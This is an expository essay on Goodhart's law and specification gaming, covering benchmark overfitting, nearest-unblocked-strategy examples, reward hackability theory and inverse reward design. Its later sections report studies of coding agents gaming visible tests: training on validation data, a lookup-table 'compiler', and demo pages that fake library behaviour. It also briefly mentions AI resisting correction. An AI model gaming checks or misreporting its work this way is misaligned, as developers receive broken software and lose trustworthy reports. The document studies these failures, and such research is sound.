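Another explanation is that the models people submit in practice tend to make very similar predictions, as Mania and colleagues (2019) argue in work described by Bertran and colleagues. A hundred similar models offer far fewer than a hundred chances to fit a test set by luck. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) showed that overfitting attacks are less effective when each question has many possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while the majority-vote attack described above involved only two possible answers.

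Bertran and colleagues tested whether successful strategies can be stated briefly. On eight tasks, AI agents based on Claude Opus trained up to several hundred models each and saw a validation score for every one. Their results on hidden data stayed close to their validation results. Another agent then condensed each successful strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a fresh agent tried to reproduce it without seeing the validation set. The fresh agent came within 5 percent of the original result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points where the first agent had set a new record. Such a short message can hold little detail about the peculiarities of thousands of validation cases, so the strategies must have worked for more general reasons. The agents did just as well when they were told only whether each model was a new best.

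The agents behaved differently when the researchers gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". At 38 of 102 recorded points, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on hidden data. Often the agents had trained on the validation examples. The researchers also made some of the tasks easier to exploit, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Failure to reproduce a result from a short summary was a useful warning sign of overfitting, since fresh agents working from 128-token summaries reproduced none of the 38 overfitted results but 58 of the 64 others.

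In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the harm from a common form of reuse, in which some researchers choose hyperparameters on the test set. Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run, such as how fast the model learns. The three trained 36,000 models across five benchmarks, in searches that each tried 30 random combinations of settings. For every search, they compared the combination that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set.

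Choosing settings by the test set inflated accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10. On MRPC, a much smaller benchmark for recognising paraphrases, the inflation was about 1 to 1.6 points. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 searches, both methods chose the same setting, so there was no inflation. The ranking of model types was the same on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, only two adjacent model types swapped places.

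This is reassuring, but a random search fixes all its settings before any results come in, so the experiment measures the winner's curse among fixed attempts, where the theory also predicts little harm. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that searches that learn from earlier results could overfit more. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds no overfitting to the validation data in about 60 percent of the searches it examines. In the rest, according to Bertran and colleagues, the overfitting was usually mild but sometimes bad enough that the default settings would have been better.

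### Leaderboards with many scores

The Ladder works because a leaderboard with one score has only one record to beat. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks with several criteria, where users may care about different combinations. A model can set a record for one combination without leading on any other, which means many more submissions produce informative feedback.

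They prove that the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows like log k, where k is the number of attempts, if the number of criteria is fixed. It grows like √k if the number of criteria grows at least in proportion to log k. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with between five and ten criteria. Each submission was a router that randomly sent each question to one of two language models. They then built a final router that sent each question to the model chosen by a majority of the routers that had done well. They called this final router a false winner if it ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the leaderboard released only new overall records, the final router was a false winner in 48.5 percent of trials on average. The rate was 95.2 percent when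 the leaderboard instead released a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. Their result suggests that a check loses its value faster if it reports each requirement separately, as it must for guided rework.

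Publishing the test questions can be worse than publishing many scores. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small language models that were trained on public test questions from HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, and could achieve strong leaderboard scores without becoming more capable in general.

### Why hand-written requirements are less forgiving

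Popular benchmarks contain thousands of cases, but a person writing requirements by hand may produce ten or fifty. With ten requirements and one attempt, the error bound is 43 percentage points. A direct calculation gives a tighter limit for a perfect score. A plan that passes all ten probably has a true pass rate of at least 74 percent, because a plan with a lower rate would pass all ten less than 5 percent of the time. If the plan is the best of 100 fixed in advance, that figure drops to 47 percent. Rationing feedback doesn't make such a small set reliable either. With 50 cases instead of 5,000, the one-bit Ladder would guarantee accuracy only to within 24 points for the first improvement and 47 for the seventh.

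Even these figures assume a random sample. Hand-written requirements, such as Gillen's nine for the coffee robot, are not a random sample, and writing 900 more would not change that.

A Kaggle entrant can't see the answers, so the majority-vote attack takes many submissions. Even with 50 yes-or-no questions, it needs about 400 random lists of answers to reach an apparent accuracy of 95 percent. The designer of the coffee robot, however, knows exactly what the noise check measures and needed only two edits to pass it. A small number of attempts is therefore less reassuring here than in a contest.

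The evidence from benchmarks is also mainly about rankings. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy can fall by more than ten points on new images, even ones chosen to resemble the old ones as closely as possible, while the ranking of classifiers stays almost the same. The old ImageNet set is therefore still good for choosing the best image classifier. But a ranking is not enough for deciding whether to carry out a plan, because a plan can be better than the alternatives and still be unacceptable.

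An optimiser may also search much harder than a Kaggle entrant. The 200 teams in the photo-quality contest made fewer than 2,000 submissions in total, while Gao and colleagues compared up to 60,000 answers to a single prompt. Researchers tend to build similar models, use familiar strategies and respond only to clear improvements. These habits probably largely explain why reused benchmarks have kept so much of their value, but an optimiser searching for any plan that passes need not share them.

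## What do hand-written checks miss, and can more careful specification close the gap?

Suppose an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that has to find its way to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot does well when she tests it on lawns and dirt paths. But her reward gives lava an arbitrary value, so if the robot later meets lava, it may drive straight in. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses lava for dramatic effect, but the mistake is ordinary. Alice's tests didn't catch it because she forgot lava when she planned them, just as she had when she wrote the reward.

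Designers who write both the goal and the check are in the same position. In the earlier calculation, plans for sound goals met each of ten held-back requirements with probability 0.99, and plans for flawed goals with probability 0.8. Ten passes raised the probability that the goal was sound to 89 percent if the results were independent, but only to 55 percent if all ten passed or failed together, as they will if they all express one author's single idea of what might go wrong. A failure would still raise the probability of a flaw to 95 percent, so a shared author weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure.

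Real checks probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that half of all flawed goals have a flaw in the author's blind spot, and that their plans pass every requirement as often as the plans for sound goals do. The plans for the other flawed goals meet each requirement independently with probability 0.8, as before. Ten passes then raise the probability of soundness to 64 percent. A hundred passes raise it to 67 percent, and more requirements from the same author can't raise it any further. (They also cause false alarms, since a sound goal would pass all hundred only 37 percent of the time.) If the author is blind to a share b of the flawed goals, the ceiling is

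1 / (1 + b).

A second author who notices half of what the first one misses lowers b from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the ceiling to 80 percent. In this example, adding one author helps more than adding ninety requirements. NASA's separate verification group for the shuttle software acted as a second author, though two people with the same training may well overlook the same things.

### The closest plan that the rules still allow

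A forgotten requirement does more harm because the robot searches for the highest-scoring plan, which tends to be strange. AI alignment researchers call this edge instantiation. The article *edge instantiation* illustrates it with Bill Hibbard's early suggestion that AI systems should aim to make humans smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, replied that such a system would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. More faces fit if each one is smaller, so maximising the number of smiles also makes them as small as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the general point that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to set the unconstrained ones to extreme values. The coffee robot hires couriers because nothing limits how much money it spends.

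Adding a rule to block one failure can leave others open. *Edge instantiation* describes an agent that has to fill a cauldron and floods the workshop. Its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which flood the workshop instead. The designers could also make the goal all-or-nothing, so that four buckets of water score 1 and extra water adds nothing. The agent might then keep refilling the cauldron to raise the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

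This pattern is known as the nearest unblocked strategy problem. If designers ban the highest-scoring plan, the next best is often similar, because whatever made the banned plan score highly is still there. The post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes the replacement as very similar in form and "maybe just as dangerous". The table shows this for the coffee robot, using invented probabilities. The robot always boils the kettle, but it can also add a backup.

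| Backup plan | Chance of coffee in time | Rule that would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Two motorcycle couriers | 99.9% | No motor vehicles |
| Two cyclists who hammer on the door | 99.8% | No knocking |
| Two cyclists and an open front door | 99.7% | Keep the front door shut |
| Two cyclists and an open window | 99.5% | Keep the windows shut |
| The visitor's mug | 99% | Leave other people's drinks alone |
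| None | 97% | |

Each rule removes one row, and the robot moves down to the next. The designer needs five rules to get a plain cup of coffee, and a real planner would have a far longer table. A spending limit removes the first four rows at once, since couriers cost money however they get in, but it doesn't stop the robot from taking the visitor's mug, which is free.

In a longer example, Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI system with the goal of making people happy. Its programmers forbid it to give people heroin, so it turns to cocaine. When they ban the listed drugs, it starts to research a new one. Further bans lead it to plan a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to pay people to do so, then to run an advertising campaign. After the last ban, it goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage. Later it becomes more capable and finds a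 way to alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates. The quiet period showed only that the system's search hadn't yet reached the next gap in the rules.

Arbital lists three conditions for this problem. The system must search for whatever serves its goal, so that blocking one route sends it to another. The setting must be too rich for anyone to list all the alternatives. The system must also lack an exact definition of what people value there. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who doesn't want the agent to play in the centre can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square is nearly equivalent. A chess program can search an enormous number of positions without needing endless patches, because the rules define checkmate exactly. Hand-written rules can therefore be complete in a small, closed setting, but a house with a telephone and a front door is not that kind of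 setting.

A commenter on the article objected that sensible people won't build a system that maximises something subject to a string of improvised penalties, because the approach so clearly won't work. The reply was that advanced systems will probably maximise something over a rich set of options at some stage, even if their designers intended a different architecture. Current practice gives the objection only limited support. Most of the practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed design rewards by trial and error, and a designer who sees an agent misbehave may well add a penalty.

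Arbital recommends listing what the system may do instead of what it may not. Gillen does this by requiring the robot to use the kitchen kettle and the coffee in the cupboard. These requirements block every row of the table that has a backup, including rows nobody has thought of. They also block the forgotten thermos of hot coffee, which the owner would have welcomed.

### When two goals can disagree

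Missing details might be harmless if a roughly correct goal were safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), worked out when a proxy is completely safe. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let J(π) be the average reward that policy π earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

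In other words, some change of policy would improve the proxy and make the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each triple in the table gives the values of cleaning these rooms, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen together |
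| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom together to the kitchen alone |

Two kinds of simplification can do harm, though neither looks dangerous when written down. In the top row, leaving out the kitchen is harmless, but leaving out both the kitchen and the bedroom is not. Ignoring small differences between rooms is safe as long as no room is worth more than the other two together.

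Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot always or never cleans each room. In the top row, suppose the robot can also act at random. One policy always cleans only the attic. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 percent of the time. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (1 versus 0.9) but has a lower true value (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Each reward is a direction in the space of possible behaviours, as in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, so unless the two directions coincide, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other.

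It doesn't help to consider only policies that score near the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction. A noise check usually leaves room too, because it removes the loud policies but not the many slight variations among the quiet ones. With a finite list of policies, the theorem guarantees that there is some unhackable proxy that isn't trivial or equivalent to the true reward, but a designer who can't write down the true reward has no obvious way to find it.

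This result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't predict how often gaming will occur. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it treats both directions of disagreement alike. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on dishes and very well on what people want. By their definition, that makes the dishes reward hackable, but there is no need to worry that training will find such a policy and then abandon it. They also report that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built imperfect proxies for nine settings, and that optimising them led to gaming in five. Skalse and colleagues advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it, but someone still has to write that validation.

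### What happens to the things left out

The harm an incomplete goal does depends on how much the optimiser can take away from the things the goal omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a set of attributes that people care about, each with a lowest possible value. More of any attribute is better, but resources are too limited to maximise them all at once. The designers write a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and a robot changes the world step by step to increase the proxy.

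If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little without lowering its score and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, so it would not have settled yet.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a company runs a system that recommends content. The company cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and resources limit the sum of their squares to 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system increases the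 proxy, it might pass through 5 for each attribute, a total of 20, which is the highest possible. But it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for the others, a total of 14.1. In the researchers' own simulation, the true value also rose and then fell, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

They also prove that, under two conditions, the true value eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the designers included and however the robot optimises. The first condition is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states with a true value of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

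The philosopher Sven Neth argues that the compactness condition doesn't capture what goes wrong. *Against Proxy Optimization* considers a world where only happiness and beauty matter and the proxy counts only happiness. Starting from 3 units of each, optimising the proxy lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from 2 of each, it leads to the same final state, but the total rises from 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only one goes badly. In the second case, beauty reaches its minimum before the loss outweighs the gain in happiness. The condition is also too demanding, because it excludes any measure of value with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can surely fail in a world with such a limit.

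Neth suggests two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if each of the best achievable states keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then never leads to the best result, though it may still improve on the current state. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than the current one. Fully optimising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing.

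Designers can check Actual Balance by hand. For each thing the goal leaves out, they can ask whether they would still want the result if that thing were as bad as it could get. No cup of coffee would make up for the coffee robot's owner losing all their savings, so leaving money out of the goal is dangerous. Good coffee might be worth five minutes of noise. But designers can ask this question only about omissions they have noticed. The theorems also concern the long run, as Neth acknowledges, so designers can't use them to work out whether the harm will arrive within five minutes or five years.

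Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies that don't require a complete goal. The first is to make the robot keep every attribute the proxy omits exactly as it found it, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. This would protect the visitor's mug and the owner's savings even if the proxy included neither, but the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The second is to update the proxy regularly to include the attributes that currently matter most. Neth objects that designers would then need to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy.

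### An argument for a limit

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues in five steps that even very careful specification can't make unlimited optimisation safe for general-purpose AI.

1. Training never produces a system that meets its objective exactly, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the search for good parameters is imperfect.
2. The objective never matches what the developers want exactly, because human preferences are vague, depend on context, differ between people and are often inconsistent even within one person.
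3. Heavy optimisation stays useful if very large true values are more common than very large errors, and eventually does harm if the errors are sufficiently more common.
4. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure which case applies or find the breaking point in advance.
5. Developers should therefore limit how hard they optimise, for example by stopping early or restricting the model's capacity.

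They add that highly capable agents would tend to resist correction, so crossing the breaking point could mean losing control of them.

Most people in the field would accept the first two steps, though an error that isn't zero may still be very small. The weak point is the move from the third step to the claim that harm is a "plausible default". Maier and colleagues acknowledge that mathematicians have proved the results about large errors only for specific families of distributions. They reason that very large errors are likely because errors in a complex goal can grow along any of the many dimensions it leaves open. But having many dimensions doesn't by itself make very large errors likely, since the sum of many small, independent errors follows something close to a bell curve, which has no long tail. The likelihood depends on whether any one error can be enormous. The coffee robot's spending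 can be enormous, while its noise is limited to what couriers can make at a door in five minutes.

The recommended limit also faces the difficulty in the fourth step, because developers who don't know the breaking point can't know whether a safety margin is large enough. They would have to watch for signs of trouble during optimisation, as researchers did in the experiments with gold models. The argument still supports a narrower claim, that careful specification alone can't certify a system for unlimited optimisation. That is reason enough not to treat a well-written goal as a substitute for monitoring.

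### Can designers just specify more?

Some people reply that many supposed cases of Goodhart's law are cases of lazy specification. For example, a car dealer who pays staff for each car they sell can expect them to sell cars at a loss. The dealer wanted profit and could easily have rewarded that instead. On this view, words such as "good" and "polite" imply a list of expectations, which designers should spell out before they optimise. Designers should also imagine ways of meeting each goal that would horrify them, and add variables to prevent those outcomes.

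This is good advice. The coffee robot's designer could think of the spending limit without foreseeing motorcycles, cyclists or open windows, just by realizing that the robot might treat the owner's money as free. People who cite Goodhart's law as a reason to ignore this advice are drawing the wrong conclusion.

But adding profit still leaves out part of the dealer's goal. Staff could raise this month's profit by selling cars on credit to people who will never pay, or by promising repairs that the dealer will have to make next year. The dealer can add variables for unpaid loans and promised repairs too, once somebody has thought of them. Designers can follow the advice to look for missing variables, but it gives them no way to know when they have found them all.

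Economists have long studied this problem in contracts, which employers and firms use to set goals for each other. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws on that work to argue that misspecified rewards are "fundamental and not merely the result of poor engineering". Contracts have gaps because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and anticipating and writing down every case costs too much. Contracts still work, partly because people fill the gaps themselves. A car dealer's contract doesn't forbid staff to slash the tyres at a rival showroom, but almost all of them know that the community would condemn it, and they take that into account. The paper's main claim is that AI systems will need technical tools to fill gaps in the same way. Nobody has to list every wrong if the agent can recognise most of them, although its sense of what people condemn would then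 be another proxy.

### Stacking constraints

A subtler defender accepts that every rule has loopholes. In the usual argument, a newcomer proposes a seemingly safe goal, an expert finds a disastrous way to satisfy it, the newcomer adds a constraint, the expert finds another loophole, and eventually both give up. The defender replies that if each loophole is much harder to exploit than the last, the newcomer is making progress, much like a programmer removing bugs. The designers also don't have to make disaster impossible, as long as doing the job normally is easier or scores better.

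Some constraints make disaster much harder while barely affecting the job. An agent told to make at most a million paperclips, within a year and for under $10,000, gains nothing from turning the planet into paperclips. The time limit leaves little opportunity for plans that require years of secret preparation. A penalty for causing any death makes seizing power much less attractive, since it would be hard to subjugate billions of people without killing anyone. Each constraint has loopholes, but a harmful plan would have to evade all the constraints at once.

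Simple arithmetic supports this logic. Suppose a planner's search finds N bad plans that score higher than the normal one, and each rule independently blocks 90 percent of them. After k rules, about N × 10⁻ᵏ bad plans remain. The last column of the table instead assumes that one bad plan in a thousand lies in the rule author's blind spot, where no rule applies.

| Rules | Left of 1,000 bad plans | Left of 1,000,000 | Left of 1,000,000, with a blind spot |
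|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 1 | about 1,001 |
| 9 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | about 1,000 |

If the rules fail independently, a search a thousand times larger requires only three more rules, so designers could keep ahead of a planner that improves gradually. With the blind spot, however, adding rules beyond the sixth hardly reduces the number of surviving plans, and the optimiser needs only one such plan. The disagreement between the defender and the expert therefore depends largely on whether the rules fail independently, as the value of ten passes did.

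The defence also works much better for some harms than for others. Taking over the world involves many steps that making paperclips doesn't, and rules can target those steps. But for small harms, the bad plan is often the easiest way to reach the goal, as when taking a visitor's mug is easier than boiling a kettle, so designers can't count on difficulty to rule it out. Defenders of stacked constraints tend to accept this, and claim only that the method makes the worst outcomes less likely.

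Even when the aim is only to prevent catastrophes, constraints have two further limits. First, the rules have to mean the same thing to the system as to its designers, and a time limit is of little use if the system can change the clock. Second, tight constraints can make a system useless for large tasks. An agent whose goals extend only five minutes ahead can get coffee, but it couldn't plan a railway. The case for stacking constraints is therefore strongest for short, bounded jobs given to systems whose abilities their designers roughly understand.

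### The written goal as evidence

All these defences still depend on designers thinking of the right rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach, called inverse reward design. The robot treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, not as the definition of it. The key assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good results in the settings they have in mind. Alice's reward is therefore good evidence about grass and dirt but provides no reliable evidence about lava.

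The robot reasons in three steps.

1. It works out how it would behave under Alice's written reward in the setting she designed it for.
2. It considers many possible true rewards and gives more weight to those under which that behaviour would have been good.
3. In a new setting, it samples several of the plausible rewards and picks the plan whose worst result among them is best.

With w for a possible true reward and φ for the average features of the behaviour from the first step (how much grass it crosses, for example), the second step is

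P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability the robot assigns to w before it sees the written reward, and β describes how good the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done if w were the true reward.

Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely possibilities, that Alice doesn't mind lava or that crossing it would lose her 100 points. Her test setting had no lava, so both possibilities fit the reward she wrote equally well, and the robot still gives each a probability of one half. If crossing the lava would save 3 points' worth of travel, the worst case is a net loss of 97 points, so the robot goes around it. Alice didn't have to think of lava, because the robot only needed information about where she had tested her reward.

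Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid world. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of the test map was lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The method also helped with a form of reward gaming. Two sensors that had always agreed gave conflicting readings, and one of them gave readings for some lava that resembled those for the target. The robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors detected. In a harder version, the designer first trained a classifier to label the terrain and then wrote a reward for its labels. Every method did worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

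Under this approach, the coffee robot would be wary of couriers if its designer had tested the goal only in a house without a telephone. This improves on a list of rules, because an omission makes the robot more careful instead of leaving it free to act. But the robot would also avoid the forgotten thermos. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, even a giant pot of gold, and suggest that it should ask the designer about such cases.

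The method also requires that the robot be able to represent something close to the true reward, or no amount of evidence will lead it there. The experiments assume that designers' errors are independent, but real designers make systematic ones. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the robot must also know the training setting and the set of rewards from which the designer chose. If Alice had tested the robot beside a lava flow and failed to notice it drive in, the robot would wrongly conclude that she didn't mind.

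Arbital makes a more general objection in *Goodhart's Curse*. Designers have to write the rule a robot uses to estimate what people want. Suppose they define human values as whatever human brains want most, measured in some particular way. At first, the robot knows little about brains, so it acts cautiously and listens when people shout "stop". Later it scans a brain and finds that, by this definition, people most want heroin. It then has no reason to listen to their protests. The definition was wrong from the beginning, but the robot was cautious only while it was uncertain what the definition implied. Arbital concedes that nobody has worked out exactly when this kind of failure occurs, so the story is better read as a warning about inverse reward design than as a refutation of it.

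### How much is missing from the list?

Careful specification reduces the number of known failures, and a rule that addresses a cause can prevent many failures that nobody has listed. But careful specification can't prove that no failures remain, because a list of requirements doesn't show what its author forgot.

Comparing two independent lists can give a rough estimate of how many failures both have missed. Suppose two people independently write down ways the coffee goal could go wrong. One thinks of 20 and the other of 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's items, so their 15 are probably about half of all the possible failures, which suggests a total of 30. Together the two people have listed 25, so about five are missing. Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

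The estimate is probably too low, because both people tend to list the obvious failures and neither can list a failure they couldn't imagine. The overlap therefore makes the lists look more complete than they are. The designers can write rules against all 25 failures and hold some of those rules back as a check. Even if every plan then passes, they should still expect at least five untested ways for the goal to go wrong.

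## What happens when AI coding agents are given tests to pass?

Software tests are hand-written checks too. Each one runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with what a programmer expected. Many developers now give a request and a set of tests to a coding agent, a language model that can write, run and edit code by itself until the tests pass. Passing the tests becomes the agent's proxy goal, while the true goal is software that does what the developer asked for. Coding is a good place to study hand-written checks because researchers can withhold some tests from the agent and read its code to see how it passed the others.

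### Features that work one at a time

In *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI asked agents to write 30 programs from scratch. The reference versions range from a reader for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000 lines. For each program, the agent got a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 tests to run as it worked. The researchers kept an average of 93 more tests hidden from the agent.

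Each visible test covers a single feature. For a database, separate tests check that the program can select rows, join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might ask for all four in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and the reference version of every program passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues measure the difference as

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed,

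and call it the reward hacking gap.

In about 2,000 runs, agents built on every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, the value that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, or about 50 points from the smallest program to the largest. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. A gap of 100 points means that the code passed every visible test and no hidden one. Size is still a poor predictor of the gap in any single run, because the trend explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

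A coding agent often works inside an outer program that decides which draft to develop next. Zhao and colleagues tested three such programs. One always improves the latest draft, another does the same but keeps the best draft so far, and the third, AIDE, branches out from the draft with the highest visible score. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between visible and hidden scores was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three. AIDE gave the best hidden scores with OpenAI's Codex, but the largest gap with OpenCode, an open-source agent.

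More time didn't reliably help either. The typical gap never disappeared, and the worst gaps often grew as the search continued. The same group had seen this in an earlier experiment, where agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the program by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of a full training run that used it. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 points after 100 steps.

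In that experiment, the group also made agents review their work for signs of gaming. Doing this after a random 15 percent of steps cut the gaming rate from 78.5 to 61.5 percent, but doing it after 10 or 20 percent of steps left the rate at about 80. The drop at 15 percent may well be noise, since there is no obvious reason it should work better than 10 or 20. On a second set of tasks, a review after every improvement raised the gaming rate from 44 to 65 percent.

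The most blatant case in SpecBench involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" then looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

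An obvious response is to make the visible tests more demanding, which Zhao and colleagues tried by adding tests that combine features. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. The researchers suggest that extra tests help when an agent could have combined the features but had no incentive to, and can widen the gap when combining them is the hard part.

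### Gaming or inability?

Zhao and colleagues interpret a positive Δ as a sign that the agent has gamed the visible tests. But when they read the code, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent had written separate code for each feature, with no way for the pieces to share information. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Weaker models also had larger gaps than stronger ones, which would be surprising if Δ mainly measured skill at finding exploits.

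An agent that never cheats can produce the same pattern if it isn't capable enough. Suppose its code handles each feature correctly in 95 percent of new situations, and it fixes whatever the visible tests catch until they all pass. If each hidden test combines four features and their failures are independent, the code passes 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, of the hidden tests, so Δ is 19 points. A weaker agent that also never cheats, but gets each feature right only 85 percent of the time, can still pass every visible test. It passes only 52 percent of the hidden ones, so its Δ is 48 points.

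Another of the researchers' own cases supports this reading. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line compiler for the programming language C under continuous human supervision, using a different set of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Gaming the visible tests can't explain this 14.5-point gap, because nobody had optimised the compiler for SpecBench.

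Nearly all of that gap came from invalid programs. A C compiler should refuse to translate a program that, for example, passes three numbers to a function that takes two. This compiler passed all 900 tests it was built against but accepted many such programs, because the tests contained only valid code and never checked whether it rejected invalid code. Compiler engineers take this test suite seriously, but it has the same blind spot problem as hand-written goals.

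A developer deciding whether to release some code may not care which explanation is right, since a large gap means the code isn't ready. The explanation matters more for predicting what later models will do. Inability should shrink as models improve, and the trend across models suggests that some of the gap will shrink with it, but better models might also find better exploits.

Hidden scores over time could help separate the two. As with learned rewards, a falling hidden score is a clearer sign of harm than a widening gap, and the hidden score did fall when the lookup table replaced the real compiler. But SpecBench's published curves show only the gap. An even better comparison would include agents that never see the visible tests, to show what agents build without them.

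### A library that nothing used

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) made this comparison at Microsoft. They asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table for web pages in a different programming framework and deliver it as a library, meaning code that other developers can reuse. The agents had the complete original to copy from, so the specification left no room for misunderstanding.

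The researchers had 222 tests of the table's behaviour. A test can't operate a library directly, so each one opens a demo page in a browser, clicks on things and checks the result. In the first condition, agents had no access to the tests. In the second, they could run the tests and see each one's name and whether it passed, but not how it worked. The third was the same as the second, with an added warning to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Two versions of GitHub Copilot, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5, did the task three times under each condition, for a total of 18 runs.

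Ma and colleagues then read the code for four table functions: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The last column shows how many of the four were either missing from the library or present but not used by the demo page.

| Model | Access to the tests | Scores out of 222 | Functions missing or unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude | Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
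| Claude | Yes, without it | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT | Yes, with the warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT | Yes, without it | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries. With the tests, almost every run got a near-perfect score, but in seven of the twelve runs the agent had built some of the behaviour into the demo page. The exception, which scored 161, helps explain the pattern. That agent had access to the tests but never ran them, and it wrote a real but incomplete library, like the agents without access.

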